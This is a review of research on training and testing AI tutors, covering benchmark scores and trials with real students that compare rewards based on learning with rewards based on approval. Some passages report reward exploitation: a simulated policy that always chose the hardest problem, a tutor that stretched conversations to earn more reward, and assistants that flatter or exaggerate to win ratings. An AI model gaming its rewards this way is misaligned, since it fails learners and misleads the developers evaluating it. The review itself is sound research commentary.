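Zhang and colleagues designed their own benchmark, TutorMoments, to test whether an AI tutor's help suits the student's needs at that moment. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked points where the student needed support or was ready for a challenge. At each point, an AI tutor takes over for three messages. An LLM judge then decides whether the tutor supported the students who needed support, challenged the ones who were ready, and avoided helping too much.

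Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments twice, once telling the model only to tutor well and once explaining to it what the benchmark rewards.

| Tutor | Instructions | Suitable support | Suitable challenge | Avoids too much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO, 27 billion | Plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Same model before training | Plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
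| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion | Explained | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Same model before training | Explained | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Explained | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Explained | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With plain instructions, EDUARDO's tutor scored highest for support and for avoiding too much help, though it barely beat Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher for challenging students. When the instructions explained what the benchmark rewards, both commercial models scored much higher than EDUARDO's tutor for challenging students and for avoiding too much help.

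The untrained model also improved greatly with the better instructions. It then outscored the trained tutor with plain instructions on challenge (0.60 to 0.44) and on avoiding too much help (0.81 to 0.76). A developer could get much of the benefit by writing a good prompt. The remaining advantage of training is faster replies. The trained tutor used about 155 tokens of private reasoning per message with plain instructions, compared with about 970 for the same model before training.

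The scores also depend heavily on the simulated student and the judge. With plain instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 for suitable challenge in this experiment but 0.21 in the one by Zhang and colleagues, who used a different simulated student and judge, and more moments. They have not yet tested whether tutors with higher scores help real students learn more.

### How the tutor's behaviour changed

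TutorMoments sorts everything a tutor does into 13 kinds of move. Macina and colleagues used these categories to compare their largest tutor with the same model before training.

| Move | Share before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining, or solving the problem together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify or explain | 9.0% | 21.8% |
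| Encouraging, checking in or confirming an answer | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The trained tutor explains and supplies answers less often as a direct result of the rule against handovers. It also asks for justification more often, which is more interesting because no part of the reward refers to such requests. In one conversation, a student had to decide which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model explained that one sequence keeps adding 2 while the other keeps multiplying. The trained tutor asked, "What's the key difference between Katie's sequence and Tom's?" and the student gave that explanation.

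Hiding the tutor's words before the test gives the tutor a reason to ask the student for explanations, because only what the student wrote remains. However, the tutor did not discover this strategy entirely by itself. Its training instructions said that students remember what they put into their own words far better than what they are told, which comes close to recommending the strategy.

After training, the tutor's share of moves that step back and let the student work independently fell to 0.0%, even though the method is meant to teach students to work alone. Good tutors reduce their support as a student improves, but the benefit appears over several problems, and here every conversation covered one problem and ended with a test. Stepping back may also have been risky, because a tutor that lets a student's mistake stand until the end of the conversation fails the correctness condition.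 Training on a series of problems, with help available only on the early ones, would give the tutor an incentive to step back.

Encouragement stayed near 2% because it did not affect the reward. Training for learning gains therefore left the tutor about as warm as the model it started from.

The trained tutor's conversations also became longer, from about 7 tutor messages to 9.5. The tutor ended only 53% of them itself, compared with 82% before training, and most of the others probably reached the turn limit. The discount for long-windedness applies to each message, so adding a message doesn't reduce the reward and gives the student another chance to write something useful. Chang and colleagues had the same problem with *PEARL* until they added a penalty for extra turns.

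### From simulated mathematics students to people

The EDUARDO tutors trained with only one simulated student, so they may have learned what helps that model, with its particular mistakes, more than what helps learners in general. Macina and colleagues recommend training with a range of students. Xu and colleagues did this, but Sherpa's students differed only in which messages they blocked. Simulated students adapted to real people's records, like the chess players that Yang and colleagues simulated, would also differ in their mistakes. Researchers would still need to compare any simulated student's reactions with those of real students.

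All three methods have also been tried only on mathematics, where changing the numbers produces a new problem that a program can mark. For an essay, the nearest equivalent would be to hide the comments on the first draft and set a new question that calls for the same skill, such as answering a counterargument. Somebody would have to decide which questions need the same skill, and an LLM judge, with its usual biases, would have to mark the results. Proofs might be easier, since a program can check a formal proof, but it is difficult to vary a theorem without making it trivial or much harder.

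No human learners took part in the EDUARDO or TutorRL experiments, and in Sherpa's only human test, teachers said which replies they preferred. A developer could in principle give people EDUARDO's test by closing the chat window and setting a new problem. But a typical EDUARDO training run used 25,600 conversations, each followed by 16 attempts at the test, for a total of about 410,000 attempts. A person's first attempt at a test affects any later attempt at the same test. Real students are therefore much easier to use for testing a finished tutor than for training one.

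## Trials with real learners

Few researchers have measured whether AI tutors help people learn. In an October 2026 review of 88 studies, Adak and colleagues found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured what people had learned. Just one of those ten tested transfer or retention after a delay. Many of the other studies built benchmarks or simulated students and didn't claim to improve learning, which partly explains the low count. But even among the 34 studies that reported some outcome for a learner or a task, 24 didn't measure learning.

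Adak and colleagues conclude from the human studies that AI tutors can teach, depending on their design, how much students engage with them and when students are tested.

### One chatbot, with and without safeguards

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known trial at a large high school in Turkey and published it in PNAS in 2025. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which re-creates the trial with simulated scores, it involved nearly 1,000 students in 50 classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned each classroom to practise mathematics with no AI, with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, or with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of answers. Students then took an exam without AI and estimated how well they had done and how much they had learned.

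The table compares the two AI groups with the group that had no AI. The practice and exam figures come from Machine Herald's *AI Tutoring Reaches the Classroom at Scale* (2026), and the percentages are relative to the average score without AI.

| Group | Practice score | Exam without AI | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned no less |
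| GPT-4 with safeguards | 127% higher | No clear difference | They had done better in the exam |

Practice scores would have been a very poor reward here. Students who used the plain chatbot scored well above those without AI in practice, but did worst in the exam. Those who used the safeguarded version scored far higher than both groups in practice, yet did no better in the exam than students without AI. Students' own estimates of their learning were little better as a measure, since the plain chatbot group didn't notice the harm and the safeguarded group wrongly believed they had benefited.

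Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. It is less clear why the safeguarded version didn't help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. The trial also can't show which safeguard prevented the harm. Bastani and colleagues told the safeguarded chatbot to hold back answers, but they also made its advice more accurate by giving it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

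Plain chatbots sometimes improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and the gain persisted a week later. The essays they wrote with AI were hardly better than the other group's, but when they wrote without it a week later, they did better on style and relevance. Grading only the first essay would therefore have understated the benefit of AI, unlike in the Turkish trial, where grades on the practice exercises overstated it. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports another positive result from a laboratory experiment in which 334 students prepared for an economics exam using a textbook, with or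 without a GPT-4 tutor.

These results may differ because of how much of the learning students could skip. A student who copies the answer to a mathematics exercise misses the practice it is meant to provide. The undergraduates had to take in new information, which they could also get from a chatbot's explanation. Essays later improved more among students who had used AI to explain concepts, but those students chose how to use it, so they may already have been more interested in the topic.

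### An AI tutor against an active class

Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a more demanding alternative, an active-learning physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students had one lesson with the tutor at home and one in class, on different topics in consecutive weeks. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis of the public data, describes this crossover design, in which every student took a test before and after each lesson. Students gained more than twice as much from the lesson with the AI tutor as from the one in class. According to The Hechinger Report, they also spent less time on it and felt more engaged and motivated.

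Students therefore learned more from the lesson they preferred, unlike in Turkey or in the earlier Harvard comparison of active classes with lectures. An approval reward would have worked well here, but only because the more popular lesson happened to teach more.

The trial compares two whole lessons, so it can't show how much the tutor's feedback contributed. Students at home could work at their own pace and get help immediately, while students in class had to keep up with everyone else. KQED reports that the researchers scheduled the home lessons and watched over students on Zoom, and questions whether even motivated Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. Kestin has since tried the tutor as a homework assistant, and told KQED that it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

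### Access to a tutor that few students used

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested an AI tutor in ordinary courses, and students with access to it got lower grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report on 2,379 students and 30 instructors in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the tutor. The tutor used GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to answer questions directly or to guide students towards an answer.

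Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, but a difference that large would occur in up to one in ten such trials even if the tutor had no effect. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

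Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are too large to be credible. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. Most use came from one or two science and technology courses. He would expect such a rarely used tool to have no measurable effect.

A rough calculation supports him. If the tutor affected only the 15% who used it, each would have had to drop about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the mean by 0.37, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. Participation among users would have had to fall by six standard deviations. The share of users may have been higher in the matched sections, but it would have to be several times higher to make these figures plausible.

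The tutor could have affected students who never opened it, for example if instructors offered less help because they expected the tutor to provide it. Liu and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions, but this doesn't explain worse grades among non-users. The instructors who got the tutor may also have happened to mark more harshly or run less active course pages. With only 30 instructors, random assignment can easily leave some such imbalance.

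Even if the drop in grades is real, it has little to do with feedback. Only 0.7% of students' requests asked for feedback on their own work, while 73.8% asked for information, explanations or solutions. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students instead of giving them answers. Liu and colleagues accept that their findings apply to the tool as instructors set it up, not to tutoring with more guidance.

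Tutors that do offer guidance can have the same problem. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per term in mathematics, roughly what earlier studies found for Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Their messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Training Khanmigo better could not have helped these students much, because they so rarely read its comments.

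Use was higher for Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that can also speak. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of the 6,000 Arizona students who had access solved at least two problems a week on it. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. This was not a randomised trial, so the heavier users may have been keener on mathematics to begin with.

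### Worked solutions or guided steps, tested a week later

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to comparing two kinds of feedback on a mistake. More than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period in March 2026 on a practice website called NUMI. All had videos, exercises and immediate marking. When students without AI got a problem wrong, they saw a worked solution, much like message C. Students with AI went through the problem one step at a time with a tutor designed not to give direct answers, which is closer to message D. After further mistakes, the students with AI alternated between worked solutions and the tutor.

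Half of each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This rule was meant to make students pay more attention to the help by stopping them from skipping ahead. About a week later, everyone took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

Among students who had to answer three problems in a row correctly, the AI tutor made those who had just made a mistake 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right. They needed about one attempt fewer to reach a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer to get there, so they reached fewer problems in the class period.

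The benefit was smaller and less certain a week later. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of the students with AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without (p = 0.065). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. There was almost no difference on the matching question from the other topic, which makes it less likely that the AI group was just better at tests. Among students who could move on freely, AI made essentially no difference a week later.

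The two gains are not directly comparable, because the 8.5 points cover only students who had just made a mistake. Students with AI made fewer mistakes, so those who did make them may have differed from the students who made mistakes without AI. Students with AI could also click a button for help with the first step of a problem. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that this button explains most of the advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second, an advantage of 9.4 points shrinks to 5.9 under their most cautious assumptions, so the guided steps probably account for some of it.

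Rewarding success during practice may not improve learning, as the rule about three correct answers shows. Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, and they attempted 4.6 more problems in the first exercise, but their scores a week later did not improve. Answering three different problems correctly is a stricter test than answering just the next one correctly, which several training experiments reward. Students could still pass the stricter test by guessing, persisting until they had a lucky streak, or imitating the solution they had just read.

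### A reward for choosing the right problem

No trial has tested a tutor whose comments were trained with rewards based on real learners' later results, and Adak and colleagues describe no such tutor in their account of training methods. In the nearest case, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the use of reinforcement learning to choose practice problems in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish trial, was also on this team.

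All students had the same video lectures and the same GPT-4o tutor, which was told not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of the next problem. Both groups had to solve a minimum number of harder problems in every module. The course ended with a written exam in school, without digital devices.

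The algorithm had to estimate how well each student was doing. Students could resubmit their code until it passed, so eventual success was uninformative, and trivial edits inflated the number of submissions. A language model therefore counted only the attempts that changed the program's logic. The algorithm compared these counts with those predicted for faster and slower learners, and updated its estimate of the student after every problem.

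Let x be the share of the student's possible improvement that is still to come. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. If the next problem has difficulty a, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), the algorithm assumes that solving it changes x to

x · e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

where τ is the student's learning speed. The target difficulty, a*, is 0 while x is above 0.6, then rises to 1, 2 and 3 as x falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The reward for choosing a problem is

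1 − 0.25 × |a − a*|

Suppose τ is 0.3. After one easy problem x is 0.70, and after two it is 0.49, so the target becomes a medium problem. Choosing a medium problem then earns a reward of 1, while choosing a very hard one earns 0.5. A slower student with τ = 0.1 would need five easy problems before the target became medium. At each step, the algorithm simulated the next ten problems many times and picked the difficulty with the highest expected total reward.

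Chung and colleagues set the thresholds in this reward by hand, using teaching expertise and data from a small pilot course. They wanted to keep each student on problems that were challenging but manageable, because earlier research suggested that this sustains effort and learning. They did not include exam results in the reward, but used them afterward to test whether the whole system worked.

The algorithm raised exam scores modestly, by 0.15 standard deviations among the 770 students analyzed (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Chung and colleagues equate this to six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion relies on typical yearly gains in general skills, which are a poor comparison for an exam on one Python course.

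The gain was 0.22 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python. Based on the published figures, this difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13), so it is too early to say that experienced students don't benefit.

Both groups solved about the same number of problems. Students with the algorithm spent more time and made more attempts, and this extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain in a statistical analysis. Effort was not randomly assigned, as Chung and colleagues point out, so something else may have raised both effort and scores. Both groups had the same chatbot, but students with the algorithm used it more productively, asking for more explanations and fewer answers. The value of a tutor's reply apparently depends partly on whether the student is working on a suitable problem.

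Even this simple reward was easy to exploit. When Chung and colleagues trained a neural network on it in simulation, the network learned to choose the hardest problem every time, so they had to add heavier penalties for difficult problems at the start of a sequence. The algorithm they used with students planned ahead instead and didn't have this fault.

### Did the wording of the help matter?

Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Under every version, the chatbot had to withhold direct answers, keep replies short and work out whether the student was stuck on the problem itself or on Python. The versions differed only in their teaching emphasis, and exam scores and engagement did not differ significantly between them.

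This is one of the few tests of whether a tutor's manner affects how students do on a later exam taken without help, but it is weak. The instructions shared most of their rules, so the replies may have been similar. With 770 students, even a comparison of two equal groups would miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations about half the time. Training a model on a new reward might also change its behavior much more than slightly changing its prompt would.

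Other trials suggest that changing the help itself can affect learning. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to use as they teach. Students were more likely to master mathematics topics when their tutor had it, especially if the tutor had low ratings beforehand. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The trial didn't randomise those habits separately, but most teaching rubrics reward them.

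Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 students in UK secondary schools. The students chatted with the AI about mathematics on the platform Eedi. The results were positive, but they partly reflect the judgement of a human tutor, who reviewed each reply. LearnLM's training also relied on human preferences about teaching, not on what students later learned.

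Hardly any of this evidence concerns comments on finished work. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied such comments in a machine-learning course at Princeton with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. After a teaching assistant graded an answer, a browser extension randomly offered either an AI draft of feedback or nothing. Assistants could edit the draft, send it or ignore it. Being offered a draft made them 10.8 percentage points more likely to give any feedback. Students rated the feedback as equally useful in both conditions, and experts generally preferred feedback that began as an AI draft because it was more specific. The trial didn't measure learning. If feedback helps, students may have learned more just because they got more of it, and that wouldn't show up in ratings of individual comments.

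### What each trial isolates

A trial can only show the effect of what differs between its groups. The table lists what differed in the main trials and why each one cannot test the effect of rewarding AI feedback for improving learning.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Why it doesn't test a learning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Access to AI, and its instructions | The safeguarded version also had correct solutions |
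| Kestin and colleagues | A lesson with AI at home or an active class | Pace, setting and materials changed too |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the instructor had an AI tutor | Few students used it or asked for feedback |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy practice with an AI tutor | The practice may explain the whole gain |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Guided steps or worked solutions, and the rule for moving on | Designers chose the kind of help in advance |
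| Chung and colleagues | The order of practice problems | The reward didn't affect the tutor's replies |

The Turkish trial shows that instructions can prevent harm, and the Taipei trial shows that a well-chosen proxy reward can raise exam scores. Even together, they don't show that a proxy reward would improve the wording of comments. A model writing comments can say almost anything, whereas a model choosing a difficulty has only four options, so the one writing comments has many more ways to earn a high reward without teaching.

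To test a learning reward directly, researchers could train two tutors from the same starting model, one on approval ratings and one on the learning reward. They would randomly assign students to the tutors, give both groups the same problems, and test them without help on new problems at least a week later. A third tutor, with a good prompt and no extra training, would show whether the training was worth its cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the gain in Taipei, the trial would need about 700 students per tutor, which is feasible.

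Using real students' delayed results as the reward itself is much harder. In the NUMI trial, one kind of help raised success on a question a week later by about three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small with one test question, researchers would need about 3,900 students for each kind of help. An earlier example, which compared comments with immediate success rates of 80% and 60%, needed only about 80 students for each comment. A longer test would reduce the number, and training can pool noisy results from many similar comments without settling each comparison separately. But a developer would still need a very large number of students to take a test they may have little reason to take seriously, and many other things would affect what they know during the week before it.

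## What is lost when approval is taken out

Even a developer who could afford to test thousands of students a week after they received feedback would lose some information about what people want and what annoys them by dropping approval ratings. Test scores carry very little of that information.

### A better draft today

Someone who pastes in a job application an hour before the deadline probably wants a better application, not a writing lesson. If the tutor replies with a question, it puts its own goal of teaching ahead of theirs without checking whether they agree.

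Students often want practical help too. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) covers a cybersecurity course in which students sent an AI tutor 142,526 messages. In about 35% of them, students asked the tutor to check or fix their work. They asked for an explanation in only 8% and for a complete solution in only 3.5%.

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 programming students a chatbot that offered only hints, plus a button that revealed the solution. Half the students pressed the button in at least one of three exercises, and 14% pressed it in all three. Some were stuck or short of time, and others had finished and wanted to compare answers. The hints may also have been poor, because the chatbot couldn't see the problem description.

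Many students don't want to be handed the answer. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 66% of 330 students said they would most like hints, and 3% said the correct answer. More than half wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. One of Kapoor and colleagues' students asked them to remove the button: "don't give us the option to be lazy". A student like this wants both to learn the material and to finish by midnight, and a thumbs-up given at midnight mostly reflects the wish to finish.

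The argument for rewarding learning over approval only covers people who want to learn. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54% of science and technology students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Some of the second group may wish they worked differently, but a job applicant who uses AI as a shortcut probably doesn't. Withholding help from an adult who never asked to be taught is hard to justify.

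### Ratings are cheap

Learners can give a thumbs-up in a second, whether the feedback is on a poem or a proof. Measuring learning takes more work, because someone has to write a new task, persuade the learner to do it, and mark it.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias in them. A developer could instead test a small sample of learners and use the results to check a cheaper measure. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a similar system that the company is building. Automated graders score conversations for good teaching and for whether the learner reached their goal, and standardised tests measure skills such as memory and critical thinking.

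One of OpenAI's trials suggests that developers would have to repeat the check in each subject. More than 300 college students prepared for microeconomics and neuroscience exams with either ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary web search. Those with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance. Technical problems cut into some students' study time, so the results may have differed for reasons other than the subject. For many requests, such as help with a wedding speech, nobody has a test of learning, and ratings may be the only signal from the user.

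### Feedback that nobody uses

Feedback can't help a student who ignores it. Gan and colleagues cite research by Price and others, who found that students often didn't even collect their teachers' comments. Meyer and colleagues report on a meeting where one researcher presented a study in which negative feedback lowered students' confidence, made them feel threatened, and went unused. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) found that programming students at five community colleges tended to score higher on submissions made after checking the automated feedback than on those made after ignoring it. More diligent students may both check feedback and write better code, so this doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

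There is some evidence that students abandon tutors that guide them without solving the problem. The tutor in the cybersecurity course was instructed to work this way, and 168 of the 293 students who answered a survey had stopped using it or cut back. The most common reason, given by 77 of them, was that it was bad at harder problems. Others found it repetitive (28), wrong (20) or vague (9). *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* suggests that the ban on giving solutions made the tutor's advice more generic as the problems got harder. The course had no comparison group with a less restricted tutor, so it isn't clear how many students would have stopped or cut back anyway.

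A student leaving the tutor isn't always a bad sign. Eleven students stopped because they had outgrown it, and ten worried that relying on it would hinder their learning. Rewarding the tutor for keeping users would count both groups as failures.

Dropout can also make a tool look better than it is. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) offered GPT-4 to a random 60% of 5,831 students in a free online programming course. Only 14% of those offered GPT-4 used it. Nie and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 raised its users' exam scores by 6.8 percentage points. But the exam was optional, and 44.1% of the students offered GPT-4 took it, compared with 48.4% of the others.

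Among students who took the exam, those offered GPT-4 averaged 87.0 and the others 86.1. Counting a missed exam as zero puts the GPT-4 group behind, 38.4 to 41.7. Zero is too harsh, since students who skip an exam have still learned something, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on who takes the exam. The trial doesn't show that disliked feedback drives people away, because most of the students offered GPT-4 never used it. The announcement itself may have put some of them off.

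We can estimate how much dropout would cancel a gain in learning. Suppose the student who answered 14/3 has a 60% chance of solving a new problem a week later if she works through the hint in message D, but only 20% if she closes the window. Suppose also that everyone given message C reads the full solution and has a 40% chance. The hint is better on average if fewer than half of students close the window. If the benefit were as small as the NUMI trial's (40.2% for guided steps against 37.0% for worked solutions), and students who gave up had a 20% chance, a dropout rate of about 16% would cancel it.

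*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that learning can improve without driving students away. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. Among the 7,200 students in the trial, exam scores, measured without AI, rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Satisfaction changed by −0.11 (−0.31 to 0.10) and engagement by −0.07 (−0.35 to 0.20).

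Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. The interval for satisfaction includes a fall about as large as the gain in learning, so the trial can't rule out a substantial drop. The students were also taking university courses with exams, which are harder to quit than a chatbot.

How a tutor withholds help also seems to matter. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compares three programming tutors. One wrote the complete program in three sessions out of five. Another refused until the learner gave up, which happened in one session in six. The third conceded one point at a time before returning to questions, and gave the full answer in one session in 16. Distress was twice as common with the tutor that refused as with the one that made small concessions. It was rarest with the tutor that wrote the program, so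 a reward based on how people felt might still favour that tutor.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK trial of LearnLM in which students who got help from the supervised AI answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone, though the confidence intervals overlap. One of the supervising tutors said students "quite often" became frustrated and lost interest, so the tutor overrode the AI. A chatbot used at home has no supervisor to notice that frustration, and a run of bad ratings might be the only warning.

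### Faults that a test misses

A student can do well on a test after being insulted, misunderstood or made to wait through five repetitive hints. Vu and colleagues interviewed programming students, some of whom called their tutor "nitpicky" about wording. The tutor had also marked correct answers wrong in four cases. All of these faults are worth fixing, even if they don't lower later scores.

OpenAI similarly concluded from its sycophantic update that its own evaluations can't detect every problem and that real use helps reveal subtle ones.

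A rating doesn't identify the fault, though. Nine students in Vu and colleagues' study said the problems they were given might explain differences between their sessions, and one who rated the tutor presented as human much higher put this down to the "problem set probably". People also can't report errors they haven't noticed. One student's tutor accepted a wrong answer, which the student realised only after seeing the model answers. A button for specific complaints, such as "this misread my work", would be more useful than a thumbs-down, because someone could check the complaint against the conversation.

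Approval is also some evidence of motivation. Vu and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they feel they have a choice, are competent, and are connected to others. A reward based only on a test does little to train a tutor to support these needs, and encouragement remained rare when EDUARDO trained tutors this way. But a tutor can support these needs without flattery. Vu and colleagues' tutor let students choose how hard the next problem should be, and began with general hints so that students could find their own mistakes. Some students felt more accomplished as a result, while others found the hints vague.

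### Teaching to the test

Rewarding learning also creates new problems, because any test covers only part of a subject. Suppose a tutor is rewarded when its student solves equations like 5(x + 1) = 20. It could teach her to begin by dividing both sides by the number in front of the bracket, which gives x + 1 = 4 and then x = 3. This method works on every equation of that form. But she may never learn that the 3 in 3(x − 2) multiplies both the x and the −2, and she would then be stuck on 3(x − 2) + 2x = 14.

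Student approval wouldn't reveal this gap either, since the student would be happy with the shortcut. Developers can reduce the risk by varying the problems and keeping some kinds out of training to check whether the skill carries over. Losses in things the tests don't cover are harder to guard against. OpenAI warns that improving short-term recall might weaken persistence, motivation or creative problem solving.

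### Gains for most people, losses for some

Suppose a tutor raises later scores by 10 points for 80% of students and lowers them by 15 points for the other 20%. The average rises by 5 points, so training reinforces the tutor's behavior. The students it harms may also have something in common. Among the programmers Kapoor and colleagues studied, the weakest quarter were twice as likely as the strongest to ask for the solution every time, so a strict rule against giving solutions would affect them most. In the Maryland trial, the estimated losses were larger for first-generation students.

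An average approval rating also hides effects on minorities, so this problem is no reason to prefer approval. A developer could require a gain in every group, but estimates for small groups are very uncertain. In the online programming course, offering GPT-4 seemed to raise exam participation by 14.8 percentage points among students from the least developed countries, while lowering it overall. Only 180 active students came from those countries, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 29.0 even before Nie and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The effect on a small group will often be unclear in routine training data too, since it was unclear even in a trial with nearly 6,000 students.

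### Who keeps the records and chooses the test

A developer can use a thumbs-up without knowing who gave it. But to learn whether a comment helped a week later, the developer has to link two sessions by the same person, and after a year it could have a detailed record of what that person finds difficult. OpenAI's planned system, which it is studying with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, tracks the same learner's engagement, persistence and study strategies over time. OpenAI says the data are de-identified. Removing names helps, but the system still has to keep each learner's records together to measure change.

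If the data is only for training, a developer could avoid much of the privacy risk by giving each comment a random code, attaching the later test result to it, and then deleting the link to the student. However, checking for harm to particular groups requires some information about who the students are, so stronger privacy makes unfairness harder to detect. Researchers at the meeting Meyer and colleagues describe also asked who would own learners' data and whether companies would let outsiders keep evaluating their tools.

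Whoever chooses the test also decides what counts as improvement. If one company trains a writing tutor for millions of people on a test that rewards tidy five-paragraph essays, many of them will learn to write that way. When the tutor is trained on approval, each user applies their own standard, even if they apply it badly. OpenAI says there will be "no silver bullet" for what to optimise, and that educators should guide the trade-offs.

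In their trial, Li and colleagues measured learning mostly with each course's own exams and put the scores on a common scale, so they could pool the results without giving everyone the same exam. A developer could combine rewards from many teachers' tests in the same way. More people would then help decide what is worth learning, but they would all be teachers, who may disagree with their students about it.

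### Asking for the aim first

The simplest way to respect people's choices is to ask whether they want to improve this piece of work or get better at doing it themselves. Their answer could determine how the tutor is rewarded. An independent editor or a rubric would score the job applicant's revised application, while the reward for helping the student would come from a later test. The developer should set the wording of the question, because a tutor that could choose it might learn to steer people towards whichever aim was easier to satisfy.

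Kapoor and colleagues' data give only limited support for asking people early, before an approaching deadline may change their answers. Among students who started on the first day, 35% used the solution button at some point, compared with about half of those who started on each later day, with no clear rise towards the deadline. For homework, where the aim is usually to learn, a teacher could make the choice. Students can also learn to choose better. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* reports an experiment in a Chilean econometrics course which found that guiding how students used an AI assistant improved their learning.

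### Asking for the rating later

Ratings might also be more accurate if people gave them after seeing the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this idea with a shopping assistant in *RLHS* (2025). A customer who rates advice immediately is guessing how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by exaggerating. Customers have less to guess if they rate the advice after learning whether the product does what they needed.

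For training, Liang and colleagues used a large language model as the customer. It talked to the assistant, chose a product or bought nothing, and then compared two such conversations. In one version it compared them immediately, and in the other it did so after being shown whether the product met its requirement. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two resulting assistants and rated it before and after learning the outcome. The outcome is valued at −1 if the product fails the requirement, 0 if the person buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

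| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | Average value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

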